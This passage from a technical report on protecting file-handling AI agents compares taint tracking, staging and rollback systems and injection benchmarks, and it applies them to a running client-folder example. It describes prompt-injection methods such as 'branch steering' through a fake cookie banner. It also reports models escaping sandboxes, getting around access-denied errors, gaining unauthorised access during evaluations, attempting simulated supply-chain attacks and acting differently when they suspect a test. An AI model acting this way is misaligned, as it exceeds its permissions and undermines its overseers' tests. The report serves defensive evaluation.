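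NeuroTaint reports likely flows but gives no guarantee. On 400 scenarios from 20 agent frameworks, 92.1% of the flows it reported were real, and it found 93.5% of the real flows. Its F1 score, which combines these two measures and has a maximum of 1, was 0.928, compared with 0.522 for Fides. Cai and colleagues built the benchmark themselves around the kinds of flow that NeuroTaint targets. The comparison also penalises Fides for flagging harmless flows, which a system designed to block every doubtful call will do. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the NeuroTaint and Fides papers had not passed peer review, while CaMeL's had.

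An audit after the run can't stop a message, but the firm can use it to find out which passwords to change. To block a call, a system would have to estimate influence as the model writes. *GIF* (2026) attempts this by measuring how strongly labelled words in the prompt affect the output, and another language model then uses the measurements to make the final decision. This could reduce over-tainting, since the contract probably had little influence on the note about 1,000 files. But the firm would be replacing a fixed rule with a judgement that can be wrong, and an estimate that is too low would release a secret.

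### Carrying the designs over to the screen

An agent that uses the screen normally looks at each screenshot before choosing the next click, which CaMeL's fixed plan doesn't allow. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by having the planner write branches for the screens the agent might encounter. While the plan runs, a vision model describes the screen, a second check determines, for example, whether a cookie banner is visible, and the program follows the matching branch. The average plan had 213 lines of code and 41 tool calls, compared with 52 lines and five calls for AgentDojo tasks.

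The researchers tested this defence on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 operating the screen, the protected agent completed 28.4% of 109 tasks on the first attempt and 56.9% at least once in five attempts. The 109 tasks appear to be those that Claude had completed without protection, since the numbers match. If so, the defence made the agent fail more than two-thirds of these tasks on a single attempt. The best-of-five figure matters little for a real client folder, because a failed attempt may already have deleted something.

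The reported completion rate for UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small open model, rises from 24.4% without the defence to 29.0% with it. The 29.0% figure allows three attempts. With one attempt, counted the same way, the protected agent completes about 22% of tasks.

A version based on Fides completed 33.3% of 60 tasks on the first attempt, compared with 41.7% for the CaMeL version. It used 29.6 times as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes) as an unprotected agent, while the CaMeL version used 1.88 times as many. Fides uses more tokens because it sends the full history to the planner again at every step.

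Neither version checked where data was going. A policy can examine a call that emails a file to a named person, but a click at a screen position might log in, delete a file or share a folder. Attackers can exploit this through what Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. In their example, an advertisement imitates a cookie banner. The plan includes a step for closing cookie banners, so the agent clicks the advertisement and goes to the attacker's site without departing from the plan. The researchers tried comparing the screenshot with the page's code and asking a second model, but attacks got past both checks.

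Labels are equally hard to assign to screenshots, because a screenshot has no sharing list. One image can show the contract, a message from the contractor and an advertisement. The harness could cautiously treat the whole image as untrusted and readable only by the user, but then the agent could send almost nothing it had seen. A connector, by contrast, gives the harness a file ID to look up and a named recipient to check. A firm that relies on labels to protect the contract should therefore also block the agent from opening Google Drive in the browser or on the screen.

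## Holding changes back until they are checked, and reversing them

A tool call can pass every permission and label check and still delete the wrong file. Staging guards against this by holding a change apart from the real data until someone approves it. The change takes effect at the commit, when it becomes durable or visible to other people. After that, only a rollback can restore the earlier state.

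### Which version to set aside

To keep an edit reversible, a program has to store both the old and new versions of a file, and either one can be in the real folder. *NaSh* (Gyawali, Kallas and colleagues, 2025), a design for a command line that takes plain-language instructions, compares the two arrangements. An overlay leaves the old version in place and puts the new one in a separate layer. The agent works with the layer, while other programs still open the old version until a commit copies the layer into the real folder. An inverse overlay changes the real file immediately and saves the old version in the layer, so an undo can copy it back.

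Gyawali and colleagues prefer the inverse overlay because people often notice a mistake late. An ordinary overlay keeps other programs from using the agent's changes before the commit, and the user can't undo them afterwards. An inverse overlay lets the user work with the changed files straight away and undo the change much later, as long as there is disk space for the old versions. The design has been proposed but not tested.

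Their preference makes less sense for a synced folder. Suppose the agent copies the password list into one that the contractor can open. With an inverse overlay, the sync program uploads the list right away, and restoring the laptop's earlier state doesn't take back a copy the contractor has downloaded. With an ordinary overlay, the real folder doesn't change until the commit, so the sync program has nothing to upload before then.

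### How YoloFS stages changes on a disk

YoloFS, the file system that Zhong and colleagues built after studying 290 reports of file damage, is a kind of overlay for Linux. It covers the whole disk, and the agent's commands can reach files only through it. If the client folder were on a Linux laptop and the agent ran a tidying script on it, the process would go like this:

1. The script overwrites the contract. YoloFS copies the original into a separate store and changes only the copy.
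2. The script deletes three files and renames a folder. YoloFS records the deletions and the new name without touching the real files.
3. When the command ends, YoloFS takes a snapshot and gives the agent a list of the files that the command created, changed, deleted or renamed.
4. If the list contains something unwanted, the agent can return to the snapshot from before the command and try another way. YoloFS keeps the abandoned attempt in its log, so the user can still review it.
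5. At the end of the session, the user reviews the remaining changes and commits them, rejects them or leaves them for later. The agent can't commit its own changes.

Taking a snapshot after every command is practical because each snapshot is only a marker in a log. OverlayFS, the standard Linux overlay, needs another layer for each snapshot, and in the researchers' tests it failed at about 50.

Staging can't help with reading, because once an agent has read a password, that can't be undone. YoloFS therefore pauses when a command tries to open a sensitive path and shows the user the path, the operation and the program's name. By default, the user's home directory is treated as sensitive. The user can allow or deny the access once, or set a rule for the path, such as read-only. The rule applies to every command, so the agent can't get around it by switching from a file tool to the shell. If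 the user doesn't answer in time, YoloFS denies the access.

### Eleven commands with hidden damage

Zhong and colleagues tested whether an agent would notice damage if it received a list of changes after each command. They wrote 11 small software projects in which a routine command, such as a code formatter, also deletes or overwrites files. The harmful steps were visible in a short script in three projects and contained only in a compiled program in another three. The agent was Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and nobody told it to look for damage.

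With YoloFS, the agent undid the damage itself in eight of eleven tasks. In one of the eight, it ran a code checker, saw that two files had disappeared, judged this unusual for such a tool and went back to the earlier snapshot. In the other three tasks, it accepted the damage, which stayed in staging where the user could reject it. Without YoloFS, the same agent let the damage happen in ten of the eleven tasks. In the remaining task, it decompiled the program and asked the user before running it.

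In one of the three missed cases, the command copied source files to a new location and then deleted the originals. The agent noticed the deletion but treated it as a normal part of deployment. Moving the client folder also involves copying files and deleting the originals, so an agent that had deleted too many files might see nothing wrong in the list of changes. The user would have to catch the mistake, and the study didn't test whether users do. The study's projects had at most 41 lines of code, while a list of changes to the client folder could cover 1,000 files.

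On the 112 routine file tasks described earlier, Claude Code completed 99% with YoloFS and 98% without it. With YoloFS, the user had to act 0.4 times per task, down from 0.9, because YoloFS lets the agent work freely inside the project folder and prompts once for a path outside it. Codex without YoloFS also required 0.4 user actions per task. These counts include only the times the agent was waiting for the user, so they exclude the review before the commit.

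YoloFS stages only changes to local files. If a connector trashes a folder on Google Drive, the change happens on Google's servers, where YoloFS can't hold it back. Once the user commits a deletion in a synced folder, the sync program passes it on to the cloud as usual.

### Rewinding the agent along with its files

Restoring only the files leaves the failed attempt in the agent's context, where it can mislead later steps. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that restores the files and the context together. When the agent gets stuck, it chooses an earlier point and writes a note about what went wrong. The system restores the working folder and the conversation to that point, then adds the note.

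The researchers adapted 82 engineering tasks from existing benchmarks. GPT-5.4 completed 62.2% of them when it simply carried on after a failure, and 87.8% with AgentRewind. They also removed one part of the system at a time:

| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No rewinding | 62.2% |
| Restores context and adds the note, but leaves the files as they are | 43.9% |
| Restores files and context, but adds no note | 51.2% |
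| Restores files and adds the note, but leaves the context as it is | 65.9% |
| Full system | 87.8% |

Two of the partial versions did worse than no rewinding. If the system restores only the context, the agent no longer has a record of its latest changes, but the changes are still on the disk.

Each rejected attempt in the benchmark came with a description of the first unmet requirement, which helped the agent decide when to rewind. An agent sorting a client folder gets no such feedback. The gain was also smaller on Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing set of command-line tasks, where the completion rate rose from 78.7% to 83.1%.

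AgentRewind can't undo network requests or calls to outside services. If the agent messaged the colleague during the abandoned attempt, the restored context won't include the message unless the note mentions it, and the agent might send it again. A harness that rewinds an agent should therefore keep a separate list of everything the agent has sent.

### One check for the whole task

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, extend staging to actions that leave the machine. Their system sits between the agent and its tools. If the agent prepared an index of the client folder and a message for the colleague, Cordon would handle the task as follows:

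1. The agent opens the contract. Cordon records the result and keeps track of everything the agent later derives from it.
2. The agent renames files and writes the index. Cordon makes these changes in "shadow state", a version of the files that the agent can read back but other programs can't see.
3. The agent saves the index in the shared cloud folder and sends the message. Cordon puts both actions in an "outbox" without carrying them out.
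4. Cordon checks the task as a whole, including where the data came from, what the user has authorised, which files would change and what is waiting in the outbox.
5. If the task passes, Cordon applies the file changes and releases the outbox. If it fails, Cordon discards both. If an action needs approval, the approval covers only that action and destination, for a limited time.

Chen and colleagues argue that a check on single calls can't replace step 4, however well someone designs it. Let H be the full history of a task and π(H) the part of it that a check can observe. Suppose H is harmful, H′ is harmless, and

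> π(H) = π(H′)

The check then has the same information in both cases, so it can't reliably tell them apart.

Suppose the agent saves a note reading "15% discount" in the shared folder. In H, it took the figure from the confidential contract, while in H′ it took it from a price list that the firm had already sent to the contractor. A check based only on the save call has to allow the save in both cases or block it in both.

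The argument is sound, but it doesn't favour Cordon over other systems that track where data came from, such as Fides. It also applies to Cordon itself when the deciding fact is missing from Cordon's records. For example, if the user asks for "the client folder" and has two, the agent's actions don't show which one the user meant.

Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 workflows that each led to a harmful action, such as sending out a secret or deleting many files at once. Without protection, the agent carried out the harmful action in all 45. Cordon stopped all 45 before the commit. Versions of earlier defences stopped 14, missed 26 and detected five only after the harm.

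This comparison favours Cordon because the researchers wrote the workflows, adapted the earlier defences, and tested the kinds of harm that Cordon's rules describe. None of the six baselines tracks data from one call to the next, so the result doesn't show whether Fides would have done as well. Every workflow was harmful, so a system that blocked everything would also have scored 45 out of 45.

Chen and colleagues tested whether Cordon interferes with ordinary work by running it on parts of two standard benchmarks. The agent scored 90.0% with Cordon and 87.5% without it on one, and 100% either way on the other. They report only task scores for these runs, not the number of approval requests. Cordon could interrupt the client-folder task, because it stops a task that deletes more files than a set limit, and the office worker intends to delete 1,000 originals.

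Cordon's rollback was more thorough than Git's. In 15 trials where an agent damaged a folder, Cordon removed every change and the work could continue each time. Git's restore command typically left 73 differences, because Git doesn't restore files it isn't tracking, and the work could not continue in any trial. Resetting Git and deleting the untracked files worked in 12 trials, but failed when the agent had changed file permissions that Git doesn't record.

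A crash during the commit is harder to handle, because if it happens before Cordon has recorded that a message went out, the message may or may not have reached the colleague. Cordon resends the message only if it has evidence that the earlier attempt failed, and otherwise leaves the case for a person to resolve. Cordon also can't stage a tool whose effects it can't observe, so it either blocks the tool or records that it can't undo the action.

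An outbox doesn't suit every outward action. If Cordon held the client folder's upload until the end of the task, the agent would have no cloud copies to check before it deleted the originals. The upload has to happen during the task, in a place where it does no harm.

### Changes that have to take effect at once

Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoAgent*, look at this problem for groups of agents that work on the same live systems. They argue that nobody can make a private copy of a running server cluster for each agent. An agent that is repairing the cluster also can't leave its changes in a buffer, because it needs to observe their effect before it chooses the next step. CoAgent therefore lets most changes take effect at once, but requires each tool that makes them to have three parts:

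- **Prepare** runs just before the change and saves whatever an undo would need.
- **Execute** makes the change.
- **Reverse** restores the earlier state if the harness calls for it.

The prepare step comes first because the change may destroy the information needed to reverse it. Before a tool deletes a database, for example, it saves the database's structure and contents. A tool that moves a Drive folder could save the folder's ID, its old location and the list of people who can open it.

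In a trial with 71 server-maintenance tasks, an agent built tools as it needed them. Twelve of the tools changed something, and all 12 had a reverse step that could run. This is encouraging for server settings, where a tool can restore the old value, but less relevant to an office drive, where someone may have read a file before the reversal. CoAgent also erases the saved data when the agent's session commits, so a reverse step can't fix a mistake that someone finds the next day.

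Sending mail and making a payment cannot be reversed. CoAgent puts its agents in a fixed order at the start and rejects a call to do either until every agent earlier in the order has finished.

To undo several changes, a harness works backwards from the latest one. Sagas, a database technique that gives each step of a long job an action to offset it, follow the same rule. SagaLLM, an agent system, writes these offsetting actions when it plans the work and runs them in reverse order if a step fails. The order matters because later steps often depend on earlier ones. If the agent created a folder, uploaded files and sent a colleague a message with the link, it should correct the message before it removes the folder, so that the colleague isn't left with a dead link and no explanation.

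An offsetting action can fail too, so the harness has to log each one and be able to repeat it safely. Sagas also leave unfinished work visible, so a colleague can open the folder when only half the files are there and may act on what they find.

Some undo rules in POLAR, the gate that Kang and colleagues built, have conditions. A rule for restoring a file from the trash might have a score of 0.95, which drops to 0 once the 30-day recovery period has passed. An offsetting action scores less because it leaves some loss behind. If the loss is 0.3, the score is 0.95 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.665, below POLAR's threshold of 0.8, so the gate refuses the change. These scores are invented to illustrate POLAR's calculation. Kang and colleagues stress that the recovery sequence is a hypothesis about how to recover and doesn't prove that the recovery will work.

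A cloud service's undo functions can reverse an agent's changes, even if the laptop has lost its records. But they may not cover the route the agent uses. In the PocketOS case, the 48-hour undo applied only to deletions made on the provider's website. A firm should test the undo through the same connector its agent will use.

### Backups the agent can't delete

Undo functions fail if the agent can also destroy the saved copies, as happened to the backups stored with PocketOS's database. Git has the same weakness on a laptop because it keeps its history in an ordinary folder. Zhong and colleagues note that an agent can delete or overwrite that folder, and a clean-up script did so in the case of the 614 junctions.

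A useful backup therefore needs credentials that the agent doesn't have and can't find. A separate backup account works if its password isn't on the laptop or in the browser. A second folder on the same Google account isn't enough, because a token that can delete the client folder can probably delete its copy too. An external drive also works if the user unplugs it before the task begins, since the agent may be able to delete files on a connected drive. At 100 megabytes a second, copying the 40 GB client folder to the drive takes about seven minutes.

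The backup also has to be recent, unlike the three-month-old copy that PocketOS first restored from. The backup of the client folder contains the password list, so the user has to protect the drive as carefully as the laptop.

### Moving the client folder in stages

The laptop and Google Drive can't commit a change together, but the harness can order the steps so that an interruption leaves extra copies instead of missing files. The following protocol adds staging to the safe order and limited permissions described earlier. It assumes the user has made a backup and unplugged the backup drive. The harness keeps the log where the agent can't change it.

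1. **Record.** The harness lists every file with its path, size and checksum, and assigns a Drive ID to each file it will upload. The agent marks exact duplicates and proposes which files should stay private.
2. **Upload.** The connector creates a private Drive folder with two subfolders, "Share" and "Private", and uploads one copy of each distinct file.
3. **Compare.** The harness compares the checksums from Drive with its list.
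4. **Review.** The user checks the contents of both subfolders, the people who can open the destination, the draft message and the list of originals to delete.
5. **Publish.** The user moves "Share" to the company folder. "Private", which holds the contract and the password list, stays where it is.
6. **Notify.** The user sends the colleague the message.
7. **Delete.** A fixed script checks that each original is unchanged since step 1 and then deletes it.

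| Step | Example of a failure | State it leaves | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record | The laptop crashes | All originals; nothing on Drive | Start again |
| Upload | The connection drops partway | All originals; some private copies | Upload the missing files under their assigned IDs |
| Compare | One checksum doesn't match | All originals; one bad private copy | Upload that file under a new ID and have the user remove the bad copy |
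| Review | The user rejects the plan or doesn't answer | All originals; a private folder of up to 40 GB | Remove the private folder or come back to it later |
| Publish | The connection drops just after the user moves the folder | All originals; "Share" is either private or public within the company folder | Look up where the folder is before moving it again |
| Notify | The mail program reports an error | All originals and cloud copies; the message may have gone out | Check the sent mail before trying again |
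| Delete | The laptop crashes after 400 deletions | 600 originals; a cloud copy of every distinct file | Run the script again; it skips files that are already gone |

The deletion comes last because, until then, the originals can replace a bad or missing cloud copy. The user also publishes the folder before sending the message so that the link works when the colleague opens it.

Publishing and notifying are the two steps that nobody can fully reverse, so the review is the last chance to notice that the agent has put the password list in "Share". The user should check the destination's sharing list again just before publishing, since someone new may have gained access after the review.

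If the user changes their mind after the last step and wants the folder back on the laptop, the harness works backwards. It downloads the files and compares their checksums with the log. It can also restore exact duplicates, because the log lists every path and the harness can write the same contents to each one. The user then tells the colleague that the folder is going away, and only after that moves "Share" back to the private folder. The colleague still has both messages and any copies they made.

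### What people see and what staging costs

While changes wait for approval, the agent and the user can see different contents in the same folder. An agent working through YoloFS may report that it has removed duplicate files, while the user still sees them in the file manager. Both views are correct, but the user might delete the files by hand or ask the agent to try again. The agent's closing message should therefore list the changes still waiting for approval.

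On a full laptop, the larger problem is that a staged deletion doesn't free any space. The original stays on the disk until the commit, and YoloFS needs extra space for every existing file the agent edits. Cordon's prototype needs even more, because it copies most of the working folder before it runs a command. Copying most of a 40 GB client folder could fill the disk before the agent has done anything.

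The added delay is a smaller drawback. YoloFS read and wrote files about as fast as an ordinary Linux disk, and committing more than 100,000 files took an extra 3.5 seconds. In Cordon's 45 test workflows, the average task took 31.4 seconds when the user approved every risky action, compared with 25.6 seconds without Cordon. The user's review probably takes longer than either delay, but neither study measured how long people need to check a long list of changes or how many mistakes they find.

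### When someone else edits the same file

The longer a change waits, the more likely someone is to edit the real file in the meantime. A commit could then erase that person's work, just as a rollback can. Zhong and colleagues describe a commit procedure that puts the staged file in place, but they mention no check for later edits to the original. They leave conflicts between sessions to other systems.

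Gyawali and colleagues suggest giving each file a version number, so that a program can detect whether someone has changed it since the agent's edit. Version numbers reveal conflicts within one file but not between files. If the agent renames a contract and someone then sends a client a letter that refers to the new name, undoing the rename makes that reference wrong, even though nobody has edited the contract.

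CoAgent leaves more decisions to the model. When one agent changes something that another has already read, CoAgent notifies the second agent, which decides whether the change matters and repairs only the affected part of its work. Lyu and colleagues tested this on ten pairs of tasks that they designed to conflict. In one pair, an agent restored the correct software version on several services while another set up a copy of one of those services. Without coordination, the second agent could copy the faulty version just before the repair, and both agents would report success even though the copy was still faulty.

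Without coordination, agents left a correct result in 13% of trials. With CoAgent, the results were within about 5% of those from running the agents one after the other, and the work finished 1.4 times as fast. In five of the 100 trials, an agent received a notification but misjudged whether it mattered.

These results depend on every change going through CoAgent's tools. A colleague who edits the contract in a browser bypasses those tools, so CoAgent may not record the edit or send a notification about it. For a folder that people also use, the harness should check just before the commit whether each file still matches the version the agent started from. It should hold back any file that doesn't match and commit the others.

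Someone then has to choose between the two versions. A three-way merge can combine edits to separate paragraphs, as Waghmare and Sufi found, but a program can't check whether the combined contract still matches what the parties agreed. Whoever is responsible for the contract should make that decision, and that may not be the office worker who started the task.

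## Testing such agents and arguing that they are safe enough

Before a firm lets an agent move client folders, it needs to know how often the agent fails and what happens when it does. One successful run is weak evidence, because a model can make different tool calls when given the same request again. Repeated tests can bound the rate of accidents, but they are less useful against attackers, who look for cases that nobody tested.

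### Building a test with two stores

A realistic test lets the agent do real damage to data that nobody needs. For the client folder, the tester could prepare a disposable copy of a laptop and three Google Drive test accounts, one each for the office worker, the colleague and the contractor. The folder should contain known traps, such as two versions of the contract, a junction to another folder and a PDF with a planted instruction. Adding files that the task gives no reason to touch helps the tester notice when the agent searches too broadly.

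Each run then goes through the same steps:

1. The tester resets both stores and records every file's path, checksum, Drive ID and sharing list.
2. The agent receives the request in the words an office worker would use.
3. A script plays the user and answers approval prompts. The tester records each prompt, each answer and every outgoing connection.
4. In some runs, the tester breaks something, for example by cutting the connection after 700 files.
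5. Once the sync program has finished, the tester compares everything with the starting record.

Before running the agent, the tester lists the changes the task permits, and any other change counts as a failure. If the tester checked only the requested result, an agent that moved a folder as asked but also deleted the user's tax returns would pass.

| What to compare | A failure that would otherwise go unnoticed |
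|---|---|
| The whole laptop disk | A script followed the junction and deleted shared templates |
| Drive files by ID, including the trash | A repeated upload left 700 duplicates |
| Sharing lists | The contractor can open the password list |
| Sent mail and outgoing connections | A web request contained a client's name |
| The agent's saved notes | A password is waiting there for the next task |
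| The approval record | The user approved a deletion without seeing which files it covered |

A test that checks only the final state can miss a leak. If the agent opens a folder to anyone with the link and closes it two minutes later, the sharing lists match at the end, but an outsider may have downloaded a contract from it in between. The tester therefore also needs a record of events.

The tester also has to decide which differences matter. When Waghmare and Sufi created a table in an SQLite database and then dropped it, the database still contained an empty internal table that SQLite uses to number rows. When they compared Git folders, they checked file contents, staged changes and unfinished merges but ignored some timestamps. In a Drive folder, a changed "last modified" date may be harmless, but a changed owner is not.

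The scripted user should approve everything in some runs and follow the firm's rules in others. The first set shows what the agent does when nobody reads the approval prompts, and the difference between the two sets measures how much damage a careful user prevents. The tester should also report how many tasks the agent completed and how many prompts it showed, since an agent that refuses every request would pass all the damage checks.

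The test copy must have no route to live accounts. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published in July 2026, describes Claude models that reached the internet during tests of hacking skill and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. In a test of office work, an agent could do similar damage without hacking if the tester left a token for the firm's real drive on the laptop.

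### AgentDojo as a model

AgentDojo, the benchmark behind several results in earlier sections, applied much of this design to prompt injection. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes AgentDojo's four simulated settings: a bank, a travel service, a team chat, and an office workspace with email, a calendar and cloud storage.

In each test, the agent gets an ordinary task, such as summarising unread emails and forwarding the summary to a team leader. The benchmark places an attacker's text where outside data would appear, for example in the body of an email. The text might tell the agent to send the user's calendar to an outside server. After the run, fixed functions check the simulated accounts to see whether the attack succeeded, so no language model has to judge the result.

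As a control, AgentDojo also gives the agent each attacker's goal as a normal user request. If an agent can't send the calendar even when the user asks, its failure to send it under attack doesn't show that it resisted the attack.

*AgentDojo* (2024) introduced the original benchmark, which had 97 user tasks and 629 security cases. The paper acknowledges that the benchmark's attacks and defences were relatively simple and that it covered only text. The benchmark has no local disk, so it can't test what happens when a sync program copies a local deletion to the cloud. Its attacks are mostly planted instructions, one of six attack routes that Kim and colleagues list. The others include poisoned tool descriptions, poisoned memory and false data that contains no instructions.

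A fixed set of attacks also loses value as models improve. OpenAI has retired two of its own injection tests, one of them for connectors, because recent models score close to the maximum. *StepGuard* (2026) describes a newer benchmark, AgentDyn, with longer tasks in which the plan has to change along the way. Some of the outside content in these tasks contains helpful instructions, so an agent can't do well by ignoring every instruction it finds there. This is closer to office work, where an agent may need to follow instructions in a colleague's handover notes.

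### Injection results from 2026

Anthropic reports injection results for three kinds of work in the system card it released with Claude Opus 5. The figures below are for the model with extended thinking, which lets it reason before it acts.

| Setting | Attempts | Success without extra safeguards | Success with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 in each of 40 scenarios | 0.56% of attempts, 13 scenarios | 0.18% of attempts, 4 scenarios |
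| Operating the screen | 200 in each of 14 scenarios | 0.54% of attempts, 1 scenario | 0.25% of attempts, 1 scenario |
| Browser use in Claude Cowork | 10 in each of 129 scenarios | 3.70% of attempts, 11 scenarios | None |

The safeguards in the coding and screen tests were probes, which inspect tool results for injections before the model acts on them. In the browser test, Anthropic used Cowork's automatic mode, which adds the classifier described earlier.

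The attackers also differed. An automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan had refined its attacks on older models for the coding tests, and on the test cases themselves for screen work. Professional testers wrote the browser attacks, and Anthropic chose pages where the agent was certain to see them. Attacks in files the agent never opens can't succeed, so including them would have made the attack success rate look lower.

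The browser test is the closest of the three to the client folder because it ran in an office product. It doesn't cover text hidden in a local PDF or deletions on a synced disk.

An agent's security test results in one setting are a poor guide to its security in another. VentureBeat compared two results for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attacks succeeded. When the model operated a screen, an attacker succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% of the time with up to 200. Safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate only to 57.1%.

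Gray Swan also runs a benchmark that several developers use, which should make their results easier to compare when they test with the same attacks. Anthropic reports that an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases and against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 20.0%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% for Sol. The figures for Sol differ because Anthropic's attacks came from the first quarter of 2026, while OpenAI's 1,810 attacks also included some from April. A buyer therefore can't conclude from 2.0% and 8.5% that Opus 5 is four times as safe as Astra.

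Anthropic has since released Claude Opus 5.5, whose *System Card* (2026) reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test it includes.

### Results without an attacker

OpenAI also tested how often its models cause unintended harm in simulated workplaces with email, messaging, browsing and sales software. The tasks contained ambiguous instructions, similar-looking resources and complicated permissions, but each could be done safely. OpenAI ran them with and without a confirmation policy, which is instructions that tell the model when to pause and ask the user.

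| Outcome | Sol, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any unintended harm | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Data sent where it shouldn't go | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Unauthorised outside communication | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |

OpenAI designed the tasks to provoke mistakes, so these rates are probably higher than in everyday work, but the pattern is still relevant to the client folder. Astra caused no destructive action, but it leaked data in more than 4% of the relevant runs, and the confirmation policy did not reduce that rate. A model can only ask about a leak if it recognises that the data is going to the wrong place. OpenAI does not report the number of runs, so readers cannot tell how rare destructive actions are.

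Another test began as an agent ran into an obstacle, such as an access-denied error. Astra looked for a way around it in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for Sol. If an agent working on the client folder did this, it might open Google Drive in the browser after a connector call was refused.

Anthropic similarly claims in *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) that the model is much less likely than recent models to take actions that are hard to reverse.

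Outside evaluators can find what a developer's own tests miss. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a post by the software security company Socket, cites independent evaluations described in OpenAI's system card. In those evaluations, Astra attempted simulated attacks on people who maintain open-source software and created fake identities. Socket notes that OpenAI left these findings out of its launch announcement. The tests concerned hacking, not office work, but a firm that read only the announcement would have had too favourable a view of the model.

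Tests may also understate the risk from newer models, because these models sometimes suspect that they are being tested. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports on more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of which the model could solve only by escaping. Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, down from 39% for Mythos 5. But it and its sister model also voiced suspicion that they were in a test more often than any other recent Claude model. If a model is more careful when it suspects a test, 3.1% underestimates the rate in real use. Anthropic acknowledges that this suspicion makes the models' behaviour harder to predict.

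A firm can make its own tests harder for the agent to recognise by copying the structure of real client folders and inventing only the contents. It can also compare the test results with how the agent behaves in its first weeks of supervised work.

### What clean runs can establish

Suppose the agent moves 300 test folders without a failure. Let *p* be the chance of failure in one run. If the runs are independent, the chance that all *n* of them succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is the one that would produce a clean record only 5% of the time:

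> (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
>
> p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. After 300 clean runs, the true failure rate could be up to about 1%. To lower that bound to 0.1%, the firm would need about 3,000 clean runs. If one of the 300 runs fails, the bound rises to about 1.6%.

Even 0.1% may be too much for a large office. The chance of at least one failure in 1,000 tasks is

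> 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

or 63%. Fifty employees who each give the agent one folder per working day reach 1,000 tasks in four weeks.

The calculation also requires independent runs, and repeated attempts at the same scenario often aren't. In Anthropic's browser test, automatic mode stopped all 1,290 attempts, ten at each of 129 scenarios. If the attempts were independent, the failure rate would be below about 0.23%. But if attempts at the same scenario tend to succeed or fail together, the effective sample size is closer to 129, and the bound rises to about 2.3%.

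Averages can hide the same problem. In the screen test, 15 of 2,800 attempts (0.54%) succeeded, all in one scenario. The attacker's success rate was therefore 7.5% in that scenario and zero in the other 13, so the average understates the risk to a user whose work resembles the weak scenario.

Running the agent 300 times on one client folder would mostly measure how it handles that folder. The firm would learn more from 300 folders with different names, sizes and sharing settings. The firm should also restart its count of runs when the developer replaces the model or changes the harness, because the earlier runs tested a different system.

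### Why attackers break the calculation

The 3/n rule assumes that test cases and future tasks are drawn at random from the same population, but attackers don't choose at random. Suppose that one in 10,000 wordings of a planted instruction gets past the agent. If the firm tests 300 random wordings, there is a 97% chance that none of them works. An attacker with a subscription to the same product can keep trying wordings until one works and then put it in the PDF, so the one-in-10,000 rate no longer describes the firm's risk.

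Developers therefore report how the success rate grows with the number of attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures for the older Claude Opus 4.5. A single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time, at least one of ten succeeded 33.6% of the time, and at least one of 100 succeeded 63% of the time. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the last two figures would have been 38% and 99%. Evidently some targets resisted everything the attacker tried while others gave way quickly, and the single-attempt rate doesn't show which kind of target the client folder is.

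Anthropic argues that its tests are harsher than real attacks, because real attackers don't know the system they are attacking and risk detection when they try repeatedly. This argument is reasonable when an attacker has to send 200 emails to the same office, but it is less reassuring when the attacker can practise privately on a copy of the product.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* also recalls OpenAI's admission that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Tests of known attacks can't prove that it has been solved or that it never will be. A connector with no sharing tool protects more dependably against an instruction in a PDF to share files, because it works even if the model tries to follow the instruction.

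### Choosing which combinations to test

A harness with 20 sources and 10 sinks has 200 pairs that data could pass between. The firm would need 300 clean runs per pair, or 60,000 in total, to show that each pair leaks less than about 1% of the time. If data can also pass through any of five intermediate places, such as the agent's notes or a temporary file, that adds another 1,000 paths.

Hazard analysis reduces this number by starting from the harm. One established method is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which safety engineers at MIT developed for complex systems such as aircraft. The analyst lists the losses to avoid, maps who or what controls each part of the system, and asks how each control action could be unsafe. STPA distinguishes four ways a control action can be unsafe, and the table applies them to two actions from the running example.

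| How an action can be unsafe | Deleting the originals | Giving others access to the cloud folder |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody does it when it is needed | The laptop stays full, and the user deletes files by hand | The colleague has no contract at a client meeting |
| Someone does it when it causes harm | An original disappears although its copy is damaged | The contractor can read the password list |
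| It happens too early, too late or in the wrong order | The script runs before the checksum comparison | The folder opens before the user has removed private files |
| It stops too soon or goes on too long | The script continues into another client's folder | The contractor keeps access after the project ends |

Each entry can become a test or a rule. The analysis also lets the tester rank the 200 pairs. Suppose six of the sources contain secrets or outsiders' text, and four of the sinks reach other people. The 24 pairs that combine them deserve most of the testing, which takes 7,200 runs at 300 per pair. Often the firm can disconnect one of the tools and remove a dangerous pair with less work than testing it would take.

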